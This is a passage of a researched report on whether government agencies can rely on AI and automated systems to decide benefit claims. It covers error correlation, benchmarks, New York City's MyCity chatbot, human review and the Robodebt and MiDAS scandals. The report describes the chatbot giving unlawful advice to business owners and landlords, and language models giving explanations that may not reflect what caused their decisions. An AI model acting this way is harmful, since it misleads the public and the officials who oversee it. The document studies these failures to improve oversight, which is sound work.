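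These findings come from only two sets of tasks and depend partly on the software around each model, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a benefits office. They do suggest that an agency can't infer a system's consistency or robustness from a supplier's accuracy score. An agent that acts by itself needs to be more consistent and robust than one that drafts for an official, partly because errors can build up over many steps.

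### Scattered errors and shared faults

Suppose a system decides 100,000 claims and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent of one another, the average number of mistakes is 5,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is

√(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 69.

The agency can be confident that the total will be within about 140 of 5,000, and it can hire appeals staff to match.

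Now suppose instead that the system is normally perfect but has a 5% chance of containing one hidden fault that spoils every decision. The average is still 5,000. But the total will be either zero or 100,000, and the standard deviation is

100,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21,800.

The two systems have the same expected error rate, but only the first is predictable in a way that helps the agency plan. Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors on any two claims raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 69 to about 2,200.

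A wrongly coded rule can cause a shared fault in a hand-coded system, and an update can cause one in a general-purpose system. Testing before launch may not reveal either. For example, a trial in March can't detect a fault introduced by an update in June, or one that shows up only after a new regulation takes effect.

Using a second model to check the first helps less if the two make the same mistakes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, pairs of models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, though each agreed with the court only about half the time. They suggest that the summaries may have tilted each question towards one side, or that similar training may have made the models answer alike. If similar training is the cause, an agency that bought models from two suppliers would have less protection than it thought.

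### Public test scores

An agency without the staff to test a system may turn to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether any existing benchmark for AI agents would provide the information a public agency needs.

One set of criteria for benchmarks comes from research on public administration. Under these criteria, a benchmark should test linked steps of a process, because one official's output is usually another's input. Its tasks should be realistic ones that public bodies perform or that face similar legal demands. The results should include the cost of running the system and some measure of fairness between groups of people.

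The researchers then collected 1,304 papers with a keyword search and used a language model to label each against the criteria. To check the labels, they read 54 papers themselves, with two people assigned to each, and revised the instructions over three rounds.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested a linked process specific to the public sector. They covered court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so an agency deciding benefit claims would find none close to its own work.

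The language model agreed poorly with the experts on which benchmarks tested a linked process, but it erred by accepting too many, so a finding of "none" is more reliable. It was stricter than the experts on public-sector relevance and may have missed a few. The main result doesn't depend much on these two labels, because the lack of papers reporting both cost and fairness is nearly enough to produce it, and the model agreed well with the experts on those criteria.

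Meeting every criterion would still leave gaps. The researchers considered requiring a measure of robustness but dropped the idea because papers define it in too many ways. Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Agents looked more accurate and better calibrated on the remaining 26.

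### New York City's chatbot

These problems have appeared in a working public service, New York City's MyCity chatbot, which launched in September 2023. In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot and found that it gave business owners unlawful advice. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

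New York City kept its malfunctioning chatbot running. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and argued that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. Staff corrected some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. In March 2025 they expanded it to cover general city services.

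Auditors tested the city's chatbot again for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a full response when they changed the ending to "5 year old kid". Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

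The city and its auditors disagreed about how accurate the chatbot was. The technology office put accuracy above 95%. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the wrong number of questions, and that using the right number gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also objected that the office's figure left out answers its own staff had marked as having "room for improvement", and that its weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent answers.

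Over two months, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors presented this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the office divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%. Neither figure measures the error rate, because people who rate answers are unlikely to be typical and an unrated answer may still be wrong. Grading a random sample of answers against the city's rules, and asking each question several times, would have given a much better estimate at modest cost.

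The chatbot never left its trial phase. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down. A 2025 city law requires a new office to assess the algorithms that agencies use and to handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

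### Why a model's explanation may not be the cause

An official who asks a general-purpose system for its reasons can't be sure that the same reasons will determine its next decision, because the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. A language model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, one probable word after another. If it has already given the answer, the explanation only has to fit that answer plausibly, and nothing in the process guarantees that it matches the calculations that produced the answer.

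Asking a model for its reasoning before its answer helps somewhat, because the answer then builds on that reasoning. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told models to think step by step before choosing a winner. A legal expert then read pairs of responses in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. None of the analysis was unsound, and the responses differed only in the weight they gave each argument. Each response gave respectable grounds for its conclusion, but neither explained why the model had reached that conclusion instead of the opposite one, and part of the cause may have been a rounding difference on a server.

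In one of Suzuki's examples, the device's maker had to provide a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a study that used ten meters and concluded that the device met the requirement. In another, it quoted a different study from the same document, counted too few measurements, and concluded that the device did not. In three more runs, it concluded that the documents didn't settle the question. An examiner who saw only the first response would find a real quotation and a sensible argument.

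An agency can test a system's explanations by changing details of a case and checking whether the decision changes. It could take a set of claims, alter only the applicants' names, and run both versions many times, since a single difference might be due to chance. If the grant rate shifts and the explanations never mention names, they omit something that affects the outcome. Until a system passes tests of this kind, an official with a legal duty to give reasons shouldn't simply copy the model's explanations.

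### How consistent are people?

Courts treat deliberate randomness as serious misconduct. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give the example of James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a difficult child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from office. Yet legal systems tolerate outcomes that vary a great deal depending on which judge a person happens to get.

The disability judges' grant rates ranged from 10% to 90%, so the judges at the two extremes would have disagreed on at least 80% of claims if they had decided the same set. In Suzuki's least consistent service, two runs on the same question reached different conclusions about 14% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the judges' figure takes the two most extreme people in a large group. Still, a claimant's outcome could well depend less on chance with a mediocre language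 model than with a randomly assigned judge. Experienced judges had also disagreed on the 500 appeals, which is why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme selected them.

People also respond to things that the law tells them to ignore. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent. According to Posner in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were influenced at the margins by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. A judge would be unlikely to write that in an opinion, so the reasons people give for a decision can leave out causes too.

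The model was more predictable in this one respect, on one type of case. That doesn't necessarily make its behaviour better, since some people want judges to have sympathy. The total number of mistakes is also easier to predict when judges err independently, as in the example of 100,000 claims.

An agency can give a language model the same file 20 times and get 20 fresh decisions, both before the first real claim arrives and after every update. It can't test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the file.

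## Whether officials can catch a system's mistakes

An agency can learn from testing how often a system is wrong, but not which new cases it gets wrong. Many agencies rely on human review to find those errors. To correct one, an official has to notice that something may be wrong, have the information and time to check it, judge the case better than the system did, and be free to override the system.

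An error goes uncorrected if the official fails at any of these steps, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose an official notices 60% of a system's errors, can properly check 80% of those, reaches the right answer on 80% of the ones checked, and feels free to override the system in 90% of the remaining cases. The official corrects 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%, of the errors. Unlimited time for checking would raise this only to about 43%, because it would not improve the other three steps.

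### What governments expect of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together the seven suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

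Green's first finding is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is especially weak, since an agency can satisfy it by having someone click "approve".

He also finds that the policies make faulty systems look safe to adopt and shift the blame for errors from agency leaders and suppliers to front-line staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

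Courts have also relied on human discretion. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

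The second finding depends heavily on the first, because a policy that relied on officials to catch errors would be reasonable if they could catch most of them. The evidence on whether they can is more mixed than Green's summary suggests, and it differs from step to step.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Officials show automation bias when they accept a system's wrong recommendations or overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. Green gives the example of London police, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

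Much of the older evidence comes from studies of simple risk scores. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, people predicted how criminal defendants would behave, some after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that those who saw the recommendation predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Participants also struggled to tell when the algorithm was accurate, and racial bias affected how they used its advice.

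Public officials don't always defer to algorithms. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In all three, people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it for both algorithmic and human advice in the 904-person experiment, but not in the last experiment, whose 1,345 participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually alert. The comparison with human experts also doesn't show whether people trusted both too much.

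The closest test of officials using language models involved people who do similar work outside government. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. These caseworkers help people apply, while government staff decide whether to approve the applications. Thirty-one caseworkers answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by planting wrong suggestions.

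Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got 76% right, but they would have scored about 20 points higher by copying every suggestion. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed roughly 80%, the caseworkers were less accurate than the chatbot. The same thing happened in the hypothetical benefits agency, where the reviewer introduced more errors than they corrected.

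Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. Caseworkers working alone got 75% of these right, but those who saw a wrong suggestion got only about 30% right. The size of this effect is uncertain because only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion.

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect relationship. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. They seem to have applied a general level of trust instead of judging each suggestion.

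A wider capability gap probably makes errors harder to notice, because they become rarer. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, mainly among the more experienced recruiters. This fits the economic model in which staff put in less effort as a system improves.

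Experience and training may reduce automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why some studies find this bias and others don't. Most of those that found it had used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful, or had given experts an unfamiliar task. Three studies of experts doing tasks like their own found much weaker bias, and four found none. These studies are few, and the survey's counts don't quite add up, but the results suggest that experiments on the general public exaggerate how easily a system would mislead an experienced examiner.

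Military evidence is consistent with this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

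The cadets' training may not explain the whole difference. They were better at the task to begin with, averaging 77% in practice rounds against 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but they couldn't adjust for the different years.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the public barely distinguished between the two. An honest account of a system's test results, including the kinds of case it gets wrong, may therefore help reviewers who know how to use that information.

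### Having the information and time to check

Caseload limits how much officials can check, as at one court in Los Angeles. When a person doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys check whether its filing meets the legal requirements. These attorneys review companies' filings rather than AI output, but officials checking AI output would face the same time pressure.

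*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to manual review. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. That leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement. Law students trained by the researchers took 14.1 minutes per case.

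The time available is easy to calculate:

minutes per case = 60 × reviewing hours ÷ number of cases.

At four minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours, roughly one attorney's working year. At 14.1 minutes each, they take 7,050 hours, or about three and a half attorneys working for a year. If the court had one attorney for this work and halved that attorney's hours, each case would get two minutes.

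Hurried review lets errors through. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely. Of the audited cases, 92 came from a random sample of requests chosen without regard to the outcome, and six of those had such defects. Lack of time may not be the only cause, but an attorney can hardly compare dates and balances across 55 pages in four minutes.

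AI can help with this kind of checking. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that recommended whether a case met each of seven requirements and quoted the passages it relied on. Then 66 law students reviewed cases, some with the assistant and some without. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster on the average requirement. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although that difference was not statistically significant.

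The food stamp caseworkers did much worse than the law students at catching errors. One likely reason is that the students could open the file at the quoted line, while the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to consult other sources. Quotations from the file seem to help more than a model's account of its reasoning. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

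The students needed about 5.8 minutes for the seven requirements without the assistant and, judging by the reported time savings, still needed about 4.3 minutes with it. Experienced attorneys would probably be quicker. But if a court used all the time saved to cut staff, its reviewers could end up as hurried as before.

Some agencies may stop trying to review everything. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would let tools do the work and report back, but give them minimal privileges and monitor them continuously (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

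Rojas was talking about IT networks and tools, not benefit decisions, and an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for human involvement at the same event. But Rojas's complaint applies to any agency that promises review without providing the resources for it. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each file might satisfy a rule that requires human involvement but catch very few mistakes.

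The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

A wider gap between a system's abilities and a reviewer's can leave the reviewer with nothing to check the output against. An official can confirm the date of a debtor's last payment by reading one line in a file. But Allegheny County's screening tool estimates whether a child is likely to be removed from home within two years, and no document in the file contains the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies showing automation bias involved predictions of this kind. A more capable system may also process files faster than an agency can hire people to read them.

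### Judging better than the system

Even an official who has doubts and plenty of time may replace a good recommendation with a worse decision. Agencies often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff on some task, then ask the same staff to check it. Green, drawing on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that this makes reviewing the system's work harder than doing the original task.

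The best evidence on whether officials can catch a system's mistakes comes from bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The two groups of judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The sample had only 62 judges, so the explanation is tentative.

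A randomised trial of 1,891 cases found no significant difference in error rates between judges who were shown a widely used risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, and judges who decided without it. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendations about 70% of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, found no clear evidence that judges were right when they overrode the score. In this court, the score on its own made more errors than the judges did, so the trial could not test what happens when officials review a system that is more accurate than they are.

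All these results depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. They also depend on counting a decision as an error if it was a poor prediction of misconduct, even though the judge may have had another lawful reason for it.

The Allegheny child-welfare study is the strongest evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes in real work. A technical fault caused the county's tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many errors.

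Staff could probably spot wrong scores because they also knew what the caller had alleged, so a score that made no sense stood out. Errors caused by a technical fault may also be easier to notice than errors a tool makes when it is working normally. If a later system could also read the call notes, it might make fewer mistakes, but staff would have much less independent information to help them notice the remaining ones.

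### Being free to override

A reviewer with the formal right to overrule a system still takes a personal risk by doing so. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would carry if a released defendant reoffended.

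Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override risk scores, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too much. They also cite a study in which the effect of recommendations on sentencing weakened over time. But judges are unusually independent, more so than a benefits examiner with a daily target and a manager who questions every override. The evidence from courts therefore probably overstates how freely other officials would disagree with a system.

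Some agencies require officials to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but require neither when they agree with the system. This may prevent careless overrides, and the Allegheny staff still overrode wrong scores under such a rule. But it also makes agreement easier, which is risky given how strongly extra effort discouraged corrections in the labelling experiment.

As a system improves, a larger share of overrides are likely to be mistaken, so managers have more reason to discourage them. But this also discourages officials who have found one of the system's remaining errors.

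### Ways to strengthen review

An agency could plant recommendations it knows are wrong and measure how many its officials catch. Suppose it plants 100 among 10,000 ordinary claims and an official catches 10. The official's true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to show that review is weak. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and the agency must remove them before they affect a claimant. Planting might also keep officials alert by making errors more common, but the review by Lyell and Coiera supports this only indirectly.

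Auditing how quickly officials approve files takes less work. An official who approves a 55-page file in 30 seconds hasn't checked it. But a normal speed is weak evidence of a careful check. The food stamp caseworkers took about as long per question with the chatbot (37 seconds) as without it (38 seconds) and still accepted many of its wrong suggestions. Faster review isn't always worse either, since the law students with the assistant were both quicker and more accurate. Speed records can identify approvals too fast to have involved a real check, but they are a poor basis for rewarding or punishing staff.

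Some guidance treats a very low override rate as a sign that a decision is effectively automated. But officials should agree with an accurate system most of the time, and a target for disagreement would encourage them to overrule it when it is right.

A more promising method is to have officials write down a decision and their reasons before they see the system's output. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better after making a preliminary decision, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first. The method also preserves a record of the official's independent judgment. But people may cling to their first answer. In the West Point comparison, where everyone answered before seeing the advice, participants rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

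The other drawback is that the method takes longer, because the official has to do the whole job. In the Los Angeles court, it would take about 14 minutes per case instead of four. An agency could reserve the method for a random sample and for the types of case where the system does worst, and use the results to check both the system and the reviewers.

None of these methods shows whether review improves decisions overall. To find out, an agency has to test the reviewer and the system together. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk uses. Its author had found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Green likewise argues that agencies should have evidence that oversight works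 before they adopt an algorithm.

Such a trial could compare the system alone, officials alone, and officials using the system, on cases where experts have already settled the correct answers. The officials should be the agency's own staff, with their usual caseload and time per case, since a test under easier conditions would overstate how well they catch mistakes. The agency would need to repeat the trial after a major update, because reviewers who knew the old system's weaknesses may look for the wrong errors in the new one. If officials using the system do no better than the system alone, the agency could move their time to cases where their review does improve decisions.

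## How wrong decisions are found, challenged and undone

Once an error gets past the reviewing official and takes effect, somebody has to notice it, somebody with enough power has to stop the system, and the agency has to repair the damage. Benefit agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan did all of this far too slowly. The faults were mostly in rules that any official could have read and understood, so the capability gap explains little of what went wrong.

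### Three simple rules

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but employers reported one total for a period that was often the whole year. If the recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period, a method officials called income averaging.

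Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so the worker appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

The size of the resulting debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. Take an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The apparent overpayment is

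13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200,

and the scheme's 10% penalty would bring it to A$5,720. The worker actually owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if pay was steady over exactly the period the employer reported, and many people who move on and off benefits have irregular work.

The department had compared the same records for years, but only to decide whom to investigate. Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt royal commission, describes the earlier process in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years and was meant to run with as few staff as possible.

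Michigan's unemployment agency used a US$52 million system called MiDAS to find and decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The judge in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) described the agency's "logic trees", fixed sequences of questions that led to a verdict. They required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer a questionnaire, although failing to answer is very poor evidence of the deliberate deception that fraud involves.

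Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). NL Times (2020) reports that the office treated dual nationality as suspicious and, from 2012, regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution.

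The Dutch case is the least simple. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the tax office had used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model affected who came under suspicion, and parents had no way to find out why. But the demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law, and it would have ruined families however the office had chosen them.

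### Silence as evidence of guilt

In Australia and Michigan, the burden of proof fell on the person accused rather than the agency, and the system treated silence as an admission.

Australians had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the first letters so that people would respond online. The letters went to the addresses on file, which were often out of date. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone. By late January 2017, this was true for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

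Teddy Broe, one of the lead plaintiffs in Michigan, did not at first protest the finding that he was ineligible for benefits. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he later explained that he had never received the agency's messages. By then the agency was demanding more than US$8,000 from him. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that lawyers for other claimants found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings.

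Carr, citing press reports, says that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that the error rate was 93%. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, described a fuller state review in 2018. About 85% of the fraud findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of those in which staff took some part. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It didn't reduce them nearly enough, probably because staff were applying the same logic trees. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded the claimants' complaint that officials followed the trees as rigidly as the software did.

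### Who saw the errors

People noticed Robodebt's central fault before it began and repeatedly afterwards. Holmes's history of it in the Tasmanian Times is largely about departments receiving correct advice and finding ways not to act on it.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging fits the law | The cabinet proposal leaves out any mention of averaging |
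| December 2016 | The main body for welfare charities lists the scheme's errors in a letter to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics in the media |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging can't prove a debt | Officials fix those individual cases, don't appeal and carry on |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice calls averaging impermissible | Officials never ask for a final version |
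| March 2019 | Government solicitors reach the same view in a court case | Officials recalculate that person's debt as zero to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agrees | The government settles a second case and stops the practice in November |

Seeing the problem took no special technical skill. Terry Carney, the tribunal member who made the March 2017 ruling, told The Canberra Times that the issue was simple and that he had known he was right "pretty much from the beginning". A contributor to Austaxpolicy who wrote about averaging in 2017 remembered thinking that the benefits agency "couldn't possibly have done that".

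The summary of *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, concludes that the administrative courts knew the results of the policy were devastating and ignored them. The highest of these courts, a division of the Council of State, did not abandon the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

### Why it took so long to stop them

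Each government had a financial reason to keep going. Australia's cabinet expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt, mostly from the new debts. Michigan's agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments. The Dutch agencies justified fraud work with business cases that counted the money they would recover, which, according to the inquiry, encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. When a government has already budgeted for such savings, each error it corrects leaves it with less money than it planned for.

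The bodies that might have intervened mostly depended on the departments for information. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion supporting income averaging. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, they handed it over with a false account of why it no longer applied. He decided not to question the scheme's legality, and ministers cited his report as proof that it was lawful. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled the social services department in 2015. It cleared four others. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions to its investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

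The tribunal could cancel individual debts but couldn't end the Robodebt scheme, because each ruling settled only one person's case. From late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. The tribunal didn't publish first-level rulings, so people who appealed later couldn't cite them. The department also cancelled the debt in the March 2019 case to try to avoid a judgment that would have applied to everyone. An agency that can choose which cases to concede can keep relying on a weak legal position for a long time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level rulings that raise important points of law, and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

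*System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) distinguishes control before a law takes effect, which is parliament's job, from control afterwards, which parliament shares with the courts. It examines failures of both in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch MPs had passed poor laws, left the flaws in place and, along with journalists, pushed for a harder line on fraud. Parliament was therefore partly responsible for the situation of the parents it might have rescued.

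The agency that ran MiDAS stopped using it to decide fraud cases after less than two years, but claimants waited much longer for the courts. An appeal court dismissed their case in 2017, ruling that they had sued too late. The state's supreme court revived most of the case in 2019 and in 2022 considered whether they could claim damages at all.

### What it took to undo the decisions

The case of Grant Bauserman, the other lead plaintiff in Michigan, shows that a timely appeal did not always prevent collection. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed US$19,910. He protested on time, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before resolving the matter. It accepted in September 2015 that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it returned the money.

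A refund doesn't make up for the harm people suffer before they receive it. Carr lists lost homes, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and failed credit checks among people accused through MiDAS. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court voted 4–3 to allow claims for damages. It held that people can sue the state for violating their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Dissenting judges thought only the legislature should create this right to sue.

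The State of Michigan (2022) announced a US$20 million settlement three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, 2024). The settlement averages roughly US$6,700 for each of about 3,000 plaintiffs, before lawyers' fees. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, 2023).

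Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, nearly nine in ten, before the scheme ended. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts.

A first court settlement added A$112 million. The judge who approved it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in "a stuff-up (even a massive one)". The royal commission then used its special powers to force the release of thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These showed that the ordinary lawsuit had given the judge the wrong picture of what officials knew. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz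 v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 approval and accepted a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which took into account the claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law.

Of the new sum, A$475 million is for compensation. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who can prove greater losses can ask for an individual assessment, and Services Australia expects to start paying those claims in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily (2026), from a class of roughly 648,000, although some 200,000 of that class were never likely to qualify. One objector told the court that the most vulnerable claimants were the least likely to realise they had to register.

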